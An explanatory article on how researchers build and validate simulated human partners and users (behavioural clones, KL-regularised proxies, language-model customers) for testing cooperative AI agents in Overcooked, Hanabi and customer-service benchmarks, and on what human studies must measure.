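# Validating simulated human partners against real human play

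## What is a human proxy, and what is it trusted to tell us?

A human proxy is a program that stands in for a human partner or user when researchers train or test an AI agent. Suppose a team builds an agent to play Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and a score. The team pairs it with a simulated cook that imitates recordings of people playing, and the two deliver soup at a good rate over hundreds of games. No person has played with the agent, so whether the team can say it works well with people depends on how well the simulated cook stands in for them. It also depends on whether "works well" means reaching a particular score, scoring higher than a rival agent, or improving on last month's version.

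*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) brought this way of testing to Overcooked. Researchers have since used it for the card game Hanabi and for customer-service agents whose customers are language models.

### The two games

The research version of Overcooked has only onions, dishes and soup. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the pair 20 points. At each timestep a player moves in one of four directions, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 timesteps.

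The difficulty comes from the kitchen's floor plan, and there are five plans. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some jobs than to others. Coordination Ring sends both cooks around a loop, where they can meet head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quick method is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around, which is not obvious.

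Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point for each card in the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

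On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and costs one of eight shared information tokens;
- discard a card, which wins a token back;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card is not the next in its stack.

A game of Hanabi ends when the stacks are complete, when the team loses all three lives, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that runs out of lives scores zero. Some researchers let the team keep its points instead, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

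### Why good agents fail with strangers

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. So players also infer information from the moves their teammates choose. If a teammate points out your one red card when a more informative hint was available, you infer that the red card is playable now. A convention is a shared habit like this, which gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Regular players on the website hanab.live learn a written set called the H-group conventions.

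Agents acquire conventions too, mostly through self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. Self-play rewards any habit that both copies share, however arbitrary. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in Hanabi. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

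Researchers measure cross-play by training several agents with the same method from different random starting points and having every agent play with every other. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which arranges the scores in a square table. The average along the diagonal, where each agent plays with a copy of itself, is the self-play score, and the average of all other cells is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents depend on habits a stranger does not share. For one strong Hanabi method, Hu and colleagues measured 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

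Human partners run into the same rigidity. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the human partner filled the other pot. In Coordination Ring, the agents traveled in only one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

This problem is now much smaller among machines. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026), language models wrote game-playing programs in separate runs, with no contact between them. The programs played OvercookedV2, a harder successor to the original testbed. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarević et al., 2025) reports that self-play agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe when paired with strangers. On one layout, agents trained with ordinary self-play score 145 points in self-play and −81 in cross-play. Programs written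 by Claude Fable 5.1 score 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play.

Cross-play works as a quick first filter, because a method whose own agents cannot cooperate with one another is unlikely to do better with people. Passing the filter is much weaker evidence that an agent will cooperate well with them. Hu and colleagues took a self-play agent that scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents differing only in their random starting point, and had 20 members of a board-game club play one game each with it. The average was 9.15, even with lenient scoring that lets a losing team keep its points. An agent trained by their own method, which scrambles the colours during training so that no convention can rest on a particular colour, averaged 15.75 with the same people. Chirra and colleagues, who tested only with bots, warn readers not to take their scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination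 with humans.

### Three ways to build a proxy

The simplest proxy is a clone, which is made by behavioural cloning. This method treats imitation as classification. The input is a recorded situation, the correct answer is the action the person chose, and supervised learning adjusts the program until it gives those answers high probability. Carroll and colleagues trained their clones on about 16 recorded games per layout. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

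Clones get stuck because of a general weakness. They learn what people do in recorded situations, and one unusual move can put them in a situation that nobody recorded. Clones also tend to play worse than the people they copy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note this for chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. If a simulated partner loses games that a person would have saved, the agent under test gets blamed for the losses.

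The second type of proxy starts as a clone and then improves by reinforcement learning, that is, by playing many games and adjusting itself towards higher scores. Left alone, this would drift into the private conventions of self-play, so the designers add a penalty for departing from the clone. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, whose Hanabi proxies are the best-known case, minimise

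(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × KL(clone ‖ proxy).

The KL divergence is zero when the proxy gives every action the same probability as the clone does, and grows as their probabilities move apart. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is near 1, the proxy plays like the clone and makes the same blunders, and when λ is near 0, little keeps it playing like a person. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of anchoring a stronger player to a human clone. In Diplomacy, the anchored player predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and played substantially better, so a player can become stronger without an equal loss of resemblance to people.

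Language models made possible a third type of proxy, which needs no recordings. In *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a customer-service agent talks to a language model instructed to act as a customer. In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent never sees these instructions and has to find out what she wants through conversation. When the customer ends the chat, a program gives a score of 1 if the shop's database matches the one correct final state and the agent's messages contained the required facts, and 0 otherwise. The customer's resemblance to real people depends entirely on the language model and its instructions, since nobody fitted either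 to recordings of customers.

### Why researchers use them

Nearly every account of why researchers use human proxies starts with cost. Dizdarević and colleagues describe their proxies as "robust, cheap, and reproducible" partners. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) criticise simulated customers but grant that simulation makes evaluation less expensive and easier to organise.

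Proxies are also used because they can play games faster than people can. Hu and colleagues' human test came to 40 games, while Dizdarević and colleagues give every entrant in their challenge 1,000 games with the proxies. The gap is even larger for training, because reinforcement learning can require millions of games. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) points out that developers rarely have that kind of access to human players.

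A proxy can also repeat an interaction exactly, whereas a person who has already played a deal or made a complaint approaches it differently the second time. Yao and colleagues used this to measure consistency, running the same customer scenario repeatedly to see how often an agent succeeded every time. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task all eight times in eight attempts was about 25%.

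Proxies bear on safety less directly. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that rigid conventions can endanger people who can't adapt to them. An obvious use for a proxy is to expose such conventions before people encounter an agent that follows them, for example on the road.

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares human players with human proxies in a table. It rates human players as expensive and impossible to reproduce, but diverse and true to the partners an agent will meet. It rates human proxies as reproducible and of medium cost, but neither diverse nor true to those partners. The paper introduces a competing method, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it describes the tradeoff correctly.

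### Training partner and evaluator

A proxy can serve as a training partner, playing with the agent while it learns, or as an evaluator, playing with the finished agent to produce a score. Carroll and colleagues separated these roles by splitting their recordings in two and training a behavior-cloning model on each half. They used one model for training and held out the other for testing. In customer service, *MUA-RL* (2025) trains an agent with a simulated user, then tests it on τ-bench, which has its own simulated user.

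Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that a simulator needs different qualities for training an agent than for evaluating one. A training partner should choose its next action as a real user would. An evaluator should give the agent a score within some tolerance ε of the score it gets from real users. They ranked simulators on both criteria for five user populations, using two measures of similar behaviour. In six of the ten comparisons, simulators that ranked higher on one criterion tended to rank lower on the other. The evidence is thin, because each ranking included only four simulators and the researchers judged whether dialogues had succeeded with their own formula rather than by asking users. It is enough to show that the two criteria can favour different simulators, but not how often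 they do.

### Three claims about people

S_H(a) is the expected score of agent a when it plays with a person drawn at random from a stated population H. S_P(a) is its expected score when it plays with the proxy P. Both are averaged over chance in the game, such as the shuffle of a Hanabi deck.

The definition of S_H has to include which people the agent plays with. Hu and colleagues tested with club members who knew Hanabi but were not experts, while Dizdarević and colleagues released two-player games from hanab.live with an average score of 23.37 out of 25. There is no reason to expect an agent to have the same S_H with both groups. S_P also depends on the choice of proxy. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent's success rate went from 67.0% to 75.9%.

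A team might use S_P to support any of three claims:

1. Calibration: S_P(a) is close to S_H(a). A company needs this before it tells clients that its agent resolves 70% of requests.
2. Ranking agreement: if S_P(a) is greater than S_P(b), then S_H(a) is greater than S_H(b). This is enough for choosing between two finished agents.
3. Transfer of improvements: if a change to an agent raises S_P, it also raises S_H. Developers rely on this whenever they use a proxy's score to decide what to change next.

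The claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be worthless for another. Here are four imaginary Overcooked agents with invented scores:

| Agent | S_H, with people | S_P, with proxy X | S_P, with proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 190 | 70 |
| B | 100 | 175 | 85 |
| C | 80 | 150 | 95 |
| D | 60 | 140 | 110 |
| Average | 90 | 163.75 | 90 |

Proxy X ranks the agents correctly, but each of its scores is at least 70 points too high. A team could use X to pick an agent, but publishing its 190 as a forecast for people would be badly wrong. Proxy Y matches the human average exactly because its errors (−50, −15, +15 and +50) cancel, but it reverses the order of the agents. A team that relied on Y to pick an agent would release D, the worst of the four.

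Calibration therefore has to hold for each agent individually. If every S_P(a) is within ε of S_H(a), the proxy also ranks correctly any two agents whose proxy scores differ by more than 2ε, because errors can account for at most 2ε of the difference. If ε is 10 points, a 25-point difference is enough to tell which agent is better with people, but a 15-point difference is not.

Transfer is the hardest of the three to check in advance. Suppose the makers of B then train it against proxy X, and its score with X rises from 175 to 200 while its score with people falls from 100 to 85. The table does not rule this out, because none of the four agents that X ranked correctly had been trained against X. Training against X reinforces whatever scores well with X, including behaviour that works only because X differs from a person. Gains that come from the proxy's errors and do not carry over to people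 are called over-optimisation. The makers of B could not detect it from the scores with X, which only rose. They would have to test the retrained agent with people again, or at least with a held-out proxy.

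## Is it enough that a proxy plays like people?

People who build a proxy usually check first whether it plays like a person, because they can do that without recruiting anyone. They hold back some of the human recordings and compare the proxy's play with those. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), a Hanabi benchmark that Dizdarević and colleagues released in 2025, is a useful example for judging how much such checks can establish, because they published the results of several.

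### Building the Hanabi proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players all followed H-group conventions, which are a set of techniques that people learn and mix rather than a single strategy, so the games vary in style. The researchers used this data to build four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

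The researchers began with clones, each of which predicts a player's next move from everything that player has seen and done so far in the game. The network carries a summary of the game from turn to turn, so it can respond differently to the same hand after different histories. After each pass through the data, they had the clone play 5,000 games with itself and kept the version with the highest average score, so they were already selecting for good play as well as imitation.

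Next, each proxy started as a copy of its clone and improved by playing with copies of itself for five billion timesteps. Training minimised the sum from the previous section, a reinforcement-learning loss with weight 1 − λ plus a KL penalty with weight λ. Minimising the loss pushes up the probability of moves that led to higher scores than the proxy expected and pushes down the rest. The penalty compares the two programs' move probabilities at each turn:

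KL(clone ‖ proxy) = Σ clone(a) × log[clone(a) / proxy(a)]

The sum runs over the possible moves a. If there are only two moves and the clone gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, a proxy that gives them 60% and 40% has a penalty of 0.09. A proxy that gives only 1% to the move the clone gives 80% has a penalty of 3.19. The penalty is therefore small when the proxy's probabilities differ slightly from the clone's, but large when the proxy almost never makes a move that the clone makes often. The weight λ was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

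The penalty applies in every situation that comes up while the proxy plays with itself, including some that are missing from the recorded human play. In those situations, the clone's predictions are guesses, and the penalty still pulls the proxy towards them.

### What the checks can show

Reinforcement learning made the proxies much more reliable than the clones they were built from. In self-play, the two-player proxies average 22.55 and 22.97, 3 to 4 points better than their clones. The three-player clones lost all their lives in 76% and 66% of games, while their proxies do so in fewer than one game in 200. People in the dataset averaged 23.09 with two players and 22.94 with three, so the three-player proxies are still about two points short. The human averages are inflated, however, because the dataset contains no games with a score of zero. These scores show that the proxies are competent,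 but they are not evidence of human-like play, since agents with entirely private conventions also score well with themselves.

To test whether the proxies had kept the human conventions, Dizdarević and colleagues paired them with the clones. These teams scored well above clones playing with their own copies, although individual games tended to go either very well or completely wrong. In one three-player test, a clone that averaged 7.19 with its own copies averaged 18.92 with two proxies. An agent trained without the KL penalty averaged only 6.93 in the same seat, so the test can identify an agent that has drifted away from human habits.

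The researchers also trained a series of two-player agents from a single clone, changing only λ:

| λ | Zero-score games, of 5,000 | Perfect games, of 5,000 | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 143 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 247 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 0 | 1,599 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,821 | 63.4% |
| 0.70 | 113 | 1,166 | 66.8% |

The agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 did better than the clone in self-play but coordinated badly with it. At 0.70, the agent predicted human moves almost as well as the clone did (67.4%) but had started to lose whole games again. Values between 0.1 and 0.3 look like a sensible compromise. However, the clone is the standard of comparison throughout, so if it failed to pick up some human habit, a proxy that agrees with it perfectly will lack that habit too.

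Action prediction avoids that problem by comparing a proxy's choices with people's actual moves. The researchers kept 858 two-player games out of training and had each proxy predict every move. Its first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and the person's move was among its top four choices 95% of the time. With three players, the first choice was right 43% and 44% of the time. It is hard to say whether 63% is high, because Hanabi often allows several reasonable moves and two strong players with the same hand will sometimes choose differently. The best possible figure is therefore well below 100%, but nobody knows how far below.

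A bigger limitation is that, at every turn, the prediction test gives the proxy a history that people produced. If the proxy gets turn 10 wrong, the test moves on to turn 11 as though the proxy had made the human's move. In a real game, the wrong move would stand, and both players would have to deal with it.

The last numerical check compares two statistics from 50,000 self-play games with the human data. "Information per play" is the share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that a player knows when playing it. "Communicativeness" is how often a player gives a hint when a hint token is available. For two-player games, the human figures are 0.44 and 0.47. One proxy has 0.43 and 0.45, and the other has 0.44 and 0.48. This rules out a large difference in style, such as a proxy that rarely gives hints or plays only cards it is sure of, but not a difference in what the hints mean. In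 the previous section, one agent read a hint as "discard your first card" and another read the same hint as "play your second card", yet the two could be equally communicative.

Dizdarević and colleagues also went through one two-player game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed H-group conventions. They describe the mistakes as human-like, mostly cases of confusing one convention with another. That description fits some of the mistakes, but it fits less well with the player passing over a blue 3 it should have played, three turns in a row. One game, judged by the people who built the player, isn't enough evidence to tell whether its mistakes are human-like.

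None of these checks involves a person playing with a proxy. The researchers write that the "ultimate validation" of their proxies requires direct play with humans. They leave this to future work, which would compare people's performance and experience when playing with a proxy and with another person.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because the researchers keep the proxies on their own server to guard against overfitting. An entrant registers an experiment in advance and receives a private key that allows a single run of 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games. These restrictions make the scores more trustworthy, but anyone with a new idea for testing how closely the proxies resemble people needs the researchers' help.

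### A good mimic can be a terrible partner

The challenge scores its entrants on two things: how well they play with the proxies, and how well they predict human moves in the held-out games. The prediction score is a loss, which grows when an entrant gives a low probability to the move a person actually made, so lower is better. These are some of the first two-player results:

| Entrant | Average score with the proxies | Prediction loss |
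|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (OBL) | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| The proxies' own recipe, on the public games | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone of the public games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The clone predicts people best and has the worst score. In the three-player table, it also has the lowest loss (0.70) and the lowest score (3.31). OBL uses no human data. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed, known policy had chosen them, which leaves little room for private codes. That policy is random at the first level, and each later level uses the policy from the level before. The table shows the fourth level. The agent trained as a best response to a clone predicts people's moves very poorly but is still a good partner. It learned to complement its partner's moves, which is a different skill from making them.

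The comparison is a little unfair to cloning. This clone learned from at most the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, whereas the clones behind the proxies learned from more than 50 times as many and played far better. The scores also come from games with the proxies, so they measure how well agents partner with the proxies, which may differ from how well they partner with people. The same doubt applies to the average of 21.75 that Chirra and colleagues' agents had reached with the two-player proxies by November 2026.

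But the clone's 2.12 is also the AH2AC2 proxies' score when the clone is their partner, because Hanabi partners share one score. If a team picked this clone as its human proxy based on prediction loss and used it to evaluate other agents, it would conclude that the AH2AC2 proxies are among the worst partners a person could have. Yet those proxies know the human conventions and average almost 23 when they play together.

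### When the partner is a stranger

The clone collapses for the same reason Overcooked clones get stuck. It has to act in situations unlike the ones it learned from, a problem researchers call distribution shift. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that the clone makes worse choices in these situations, which lead it into even less familiar ones.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how many points a clone's errors can lose it, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result. Let H be the number of decisions in a game, each worth at most 1 point, and let ε be the probability that the clone departs at a given decision from an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. If each error lost only the points for that move, the clone would lose about εH points in total. In the worst case, the first error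 loses all the remaining points. The chance of a first error at any given step is about ε, and up to H points can remain, so the total loss grows with εH², up to a maximum of H.

A two-player Hanabi game lasts about 66 turns, or 33 for each player. With an error rate of 1%, isolated errors would lower the score by a third of a point, while compounding errors could lower it by around 11 points out of 33. Losses in real games are smaller than this worst case because players can often recover. Still, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no imitation method can improve on the H² growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert while learning.

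That analysis concerns a clone whose own moves take it into unfamiliar situations. In a cooperative game, its partner's moves can do this too. The clone learns from recordings of people playing with people, but during testing half the moves come from the agent under test. The self-play agents in Coordination Ring, for example, would travel in only one direction, and people eventually gave way to them. Two people rarely get into a standoff like that, so a clone trained on their games has hardly any examples of how a person gets out of one.

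Clones can get stuck in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues made stuck clones move at random, and Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, mention removing the option to stand still. Both fixes keep the game going by making the clone do something that the people it copies didn't do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) plots where clones and people go in three of the kitchens and finds that the clones don't cover the full range of human behaviour. It concludes that clones can't give a complete comparison between training methods.

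A clone's trouble with unfamiliar situations can have a mild effect on scores. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), cloned Overcooked partners struggled in new situations, which lowered rewards, but the results followed much the same trends as a separate test on recorded games. An uneven effect would distort comparisons between agents more. An agent that moves roughly as people do keeps the clone in situations like those in its training data, while an unusual agent leads it into new ones. If a real person would have coped with the unusual agent, the clone's mistakes lower that agent's score but not its rival's.

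Dizdarević and colleagues argue that because their proxies' network takes the whole history into account, a proxy that sees an unexpected move will from then on allow for a partner with different conventions. The architecture makes this possible, but the proxies may not adjust as a person would, since they learned from a community that shares one set of conventions and then from games with copies of themselves. They scored 21.04 with OBL, so they can work with at least one agent that never saw a human game. The scores don't show whether people would have adapted to OBL as well, or better.

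### Conventions that go missing

So far the question has been how a clone behaves when it is lost. Researchers at Honda have asked which particular human habits a clone picks up in the first place. Their tool is the convention gap, which Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, define for Hanabi as

(average failure probability from literal information) − (actual failure rate).

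Literal information means what the hints strictly say, plus what a player can work out by counting visible cards. In the worked example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Eight unseen copies fit the hints, all equally likely, and three of them are playable. On literal information alone, playing the card fails with probability 5/8. If people make plays like this and seldom fail, they must be using other information too.

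Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player acts only on the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A partner who simply likes to hint at playable cards will also produce a positive gap, so a positive gap doesn't prove there is a convention. Conventions may also exist when the gap is zero, because a player that only plays cards it is certain are playable has a gap of exactly zero.

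*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the metric to compare people with five levels of OBL agents. Pairs on hanab.live had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, against 21.7 for the highest OBL level. The two were close in common situations but differed on indirect hints, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. The finesse, which H-group players learn, is a move of this kind. When people played a card that had received no hint, right after a colour hint about another card, the literal failure probability was 69.6%, but they failed 5.7% of the time.

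The researchers then trained a clone on 1,700 of the public AH2AC2 games. As a control, they trained a second clone, with the same network and the same amount of data, on games between level-5 OBL agents. Both clones scored zero in nearly every self-play game, so the researchers instead had each clone play 500 games with a level-5 agent and counted only the clone's own plays.

The human clone had learned the most common convention, which is to play your newest card at once when your partner hints its colour. Its gap there was +59.9 points, slightly above the level-5 agents' +56.8. On indirect colour hints the clone's gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people, and on indirect rank hints it was −8.1, compared with +41.1. Its worst result came from playing its newest card when no hint had touched it. The clone had learned that people sometimes do this but not when they do it, and it failed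 95.5% of the time, while people make the play successfully, with a gap of +48.8.

Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to rarity and note that the control clone kept the overall pattern of its source (a correlation of 0.93). Rarity probably explains much of the losses. But the control is weaker evidence than it looks, because level-5 agents hardly use indirect hints, so their clone had no rare and powerful convention to lose. In the one rare situation that allows a comparison, the untouched newest card, the control clone also fell well short of its source (+2.6 against +23.5).

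The clone and the people also had different partners, which makes their results harder to compare. The +61.3 comes from games in which both players knew the finesse. The clone's −5.7 comes from games with a level-5 agent, which almost never responds to indirect hints and presumably doesn't give them deliberately. A human expert in the clone's seat might also have mistaken a hint for a finesse and lost a life. The −5.7 therefore reflects the partner's play as well as what the clone failed to learn.

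The paper limits its claims to what it tested, which was plain clones of small datasets rather than the deployed AH2AC2 proxies. Its control clones became more faithful as the data grew. Indirect colour hints precede about 1% of plays in the public games, or roughly 400 examples in 1,700 games. The full two-player dataset should contain around 25,000, which may well be enough to learn from. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen or weaken the habit, and nobody has published the convention gap of the finished proxies.

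Whether a proxy understands indirect hints would be worth measuring, because the checks that Dizdarević and colleagues ran are too coarse to show it. A proxy could misread every indirect hint and lose very little of its 63% prediction accuracy, and its rate of hinting might not change at all. An agent that had mastered the finesse would then lose lives by using it with that proxy, even though H-group players would appreciate the skill.

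### Simulated users who pass for real

Researchers can test more directly whether a language-model user resembles a person by showing people a real session and a simulated one and asking which is real. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for programming assistants in *SWE-Together*. They selected 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, and built a simulated user for each. The simulated user is a language model that receives an analysis of the original session, including what the person wanted and what prompted each message. Each time the agent under test finishes a turn, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, for instance to correct the agent or add a requirement.

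Four annotators made 312 judgments on 156 pairs of sessions. They mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the sessions are generally indistinguishable. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the interval is also compatible with annotators who can spot the real user almost 60% of the time, and four people are a small panel.

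Even if the annotators were right exactly 50% of the time, that would only show that they found nothing to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues split each original session into separate requests and checked how many the simulated user expressed, which the annotators could not have done by eye. With most agents, the simulated user expressed 72% to 74% of them. Some of the missing requests may have been unnecessary because the agent had already done the work. Even so, a session can pass for real while leaving out about a quarter of the real person's requests.

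An annotator judges whether a session could have happened, but an agent's score depends on how often each kind of session happens, which you can't learn from a single pair of transcripts. Suppose coding agent A solves 50% of tasks at the first attempt and never recovers from a failure, while agent B solves 40% at the first attempt and another 30% if the user explains what went wrong. With simulated users who always explain, B solves 70% of tasks and A solves 50%. But if only a quarter of real users explain and the rest give up, B solves 47.5% (40% plus a quarter of 30%), and A is the better agent. Each simulated session could still pass for real, because some real users do explain.

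## Why test with real players, and what must such a study measure?

A team can run every check in the previous section without having anyone play with an agent. But people react to the agent they play with, and their reactions can change which agent looks better. This happened in Coordination Ring, the Overcooked kitchen built around a loop, with agents trained by two methods. MEP trains an agent with a deliberately varied set of partners, and COLE gives it extra practice with the partners it coordinates with worst. The COLE agent scored higher with a clone, but when COLE's developers ran a study with 130 students, the students rated the MEP agent slightly better in that kitchen. The MEP agent always went round counterclockwise, so people could learn its route and plan around it. The COLE agent varied its route, which led to more conflicts.

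The developers attribute these ratings to a misconception, because a predictable agent can seem to contribute more than it does. They may be right about contribution, but the students also rated how well they understood the agent's intentions, and a high rating is accurate for an agent that always goes the same way.

### What a fixed proxy leaves out

People learn during a session. By the sixth game, a newcomer to Overcooked knows how long soup takes to cook and has some idea of what the agent will and won't do. A clone plays its sixth game the same way as its first. Even the AH2AC2 proxies, which take account of the game so far, don't get better at working with an agent from one game to the next.

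People also change strategy in the middle of a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an Overcooked agent designed to adapt to such changes. TALENTS sorts simulated partners into types, predicts what each type would do next, and gives more weight to the types whose predictions come true. It keeps every type's weight above zero so that it can switch quickly to a different type. In a test that replaced the simulated partner with a different one halfway through a game, a version without this safeguard kept responding to the first partner and scored lower in the second half.

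A simulated partner can change strategy if its designer programs the change, but people change strategy partly in response to the agent. Someone who has put three onions on a counter and watched the agent ignore them will probably stop putting them there. To simulate that, the designer has to know in advance how people react to an agent that nobody has played with yet.

Tiredness and misunderstanding raise the same difficulty. A tired player overlooks a finished soup, and a new player may think an agent waiting for a pot is stuck. A clone makes these mistakes only as often as they occur in its recordings, which came from games with other partners. It also has no opinion of the agent. A language model playing a customer could fill in a satisfaction survey, but someone would need to check its answers against those of real customers.

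### Three objections to human studies

The first objection to testing with real players is cost. In the TALENTS study, each of 119 participants received $7, plus a bonus of up to $3, for a session of about 30 minutes with three games. The total for 357 games was between $833 and $1,190, which is modest for a final comparison of three agents. At the same rate, the 1,000 two-player games that AH2AC2 gives each entrant would cost at least $2,300, and the millions of games that reinforcement learning can require would cost millions of dollars. Cost is therefore a good reason to use proxies during training and development, but a weak reason never to test the finished agent with people.

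Critics can also point out that the results depend on who took part. Of the 130 students in the COLE study, 70 had never played Overcooked. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) tested two questionnaires on 409 people in three studies, and the groups differed widely. The Hanabi players were students with an average age of 23, and about four in five were women. The drivers who rated a route planner for electric cars had an average age of 46, and 127 of the 133 were men. The students averaged 3.4 on a six-point scale of how readily they engage with technology, and the drivers averaged 4.9.

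Groups like these can't be expected to get the same score with an agent or judge it the same way. Using a proxy doesn't avoid this problem, because a clone depends just as much on who played the recorded games. A human study at least lets researchers choose the participants, ask about their experience and report results for novices and experts separately.

Small samples are the most serious of the three objections. Human studies of Overcooked agents often have a few dozen participants. Whether that is enough depends on the study's design and how small a difference the researchers hope to detect.

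### Choices in the design

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, ran a study that illustrates most of these choices. Their method, GOAT, trains an agent with simulated partners while a second program, the adversary, looks for partners that the agent handles badly. An adversary that only tried to lower the score would pick useless partners, and in one experiment it settled on a partner that stood still in a corner. GOAT's adversary instead maximises

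regret = (partner's score with its own copy) − (partner's score with the agent).

A partner that can't cook scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The adversary has to find partners that score well with a copy of themselves but poorly with the agent.

The researchers recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played six rounds, one with GOAT and one with each of five rival agents, in random order. The rounds took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the harder Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its scores did not differ significantly from those of MEP or GAMMA, which randomly samples partners from the same kind of model. In tests with a clone,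 however, GOAT had beaten both methods in both kitchens.

Since every participant played with all six agents, differences in skill largely cancel out, because an expert raises all six scores. But each game affects the ones after it. By the sixth round, people are more practised, perhaps more tired, and may still have habits they picked up from an earlier agent. Random order keeps these effects from systematically favouring one agent, but they still add noise. Each agent was also the first partner of only about seven people, too few to tell how well it works with someone who has never played.

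Researchers can shorten the session by having each person play with only some of the agents. In the COLE study, each student played with the COLE agent and one of four rivals, so the comparison with MEP rests on roughly a quarter of the 130 students. In the TALENTS study, each participant played with all three agents, but in only one of three kitchens. This kept the session to half an hour and let every participant compare the agents.

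**Number of training runs.** A study that tests only one agent per method can't separate the quality of the method from chance variation between training runs. Chaudhary and colleagues trained each method five times and drew one of the five agents at random for each round. Adding participants can't make up for too few runs. If the true scores of agents from different runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, a five-run estimate of the method's average has a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 points, even with thousands of participants.

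The TALENTS version of Overcooked runs at ten steps a second, but people usually manage only three or four actions a second. An agent acting at every step could do most of the cooking alone, and the score would then be a poor measure of cooperation. The researchers therefore slowed their agents to human speed, though they acknowledge that the delay may interfere with the agents' long-term planning.

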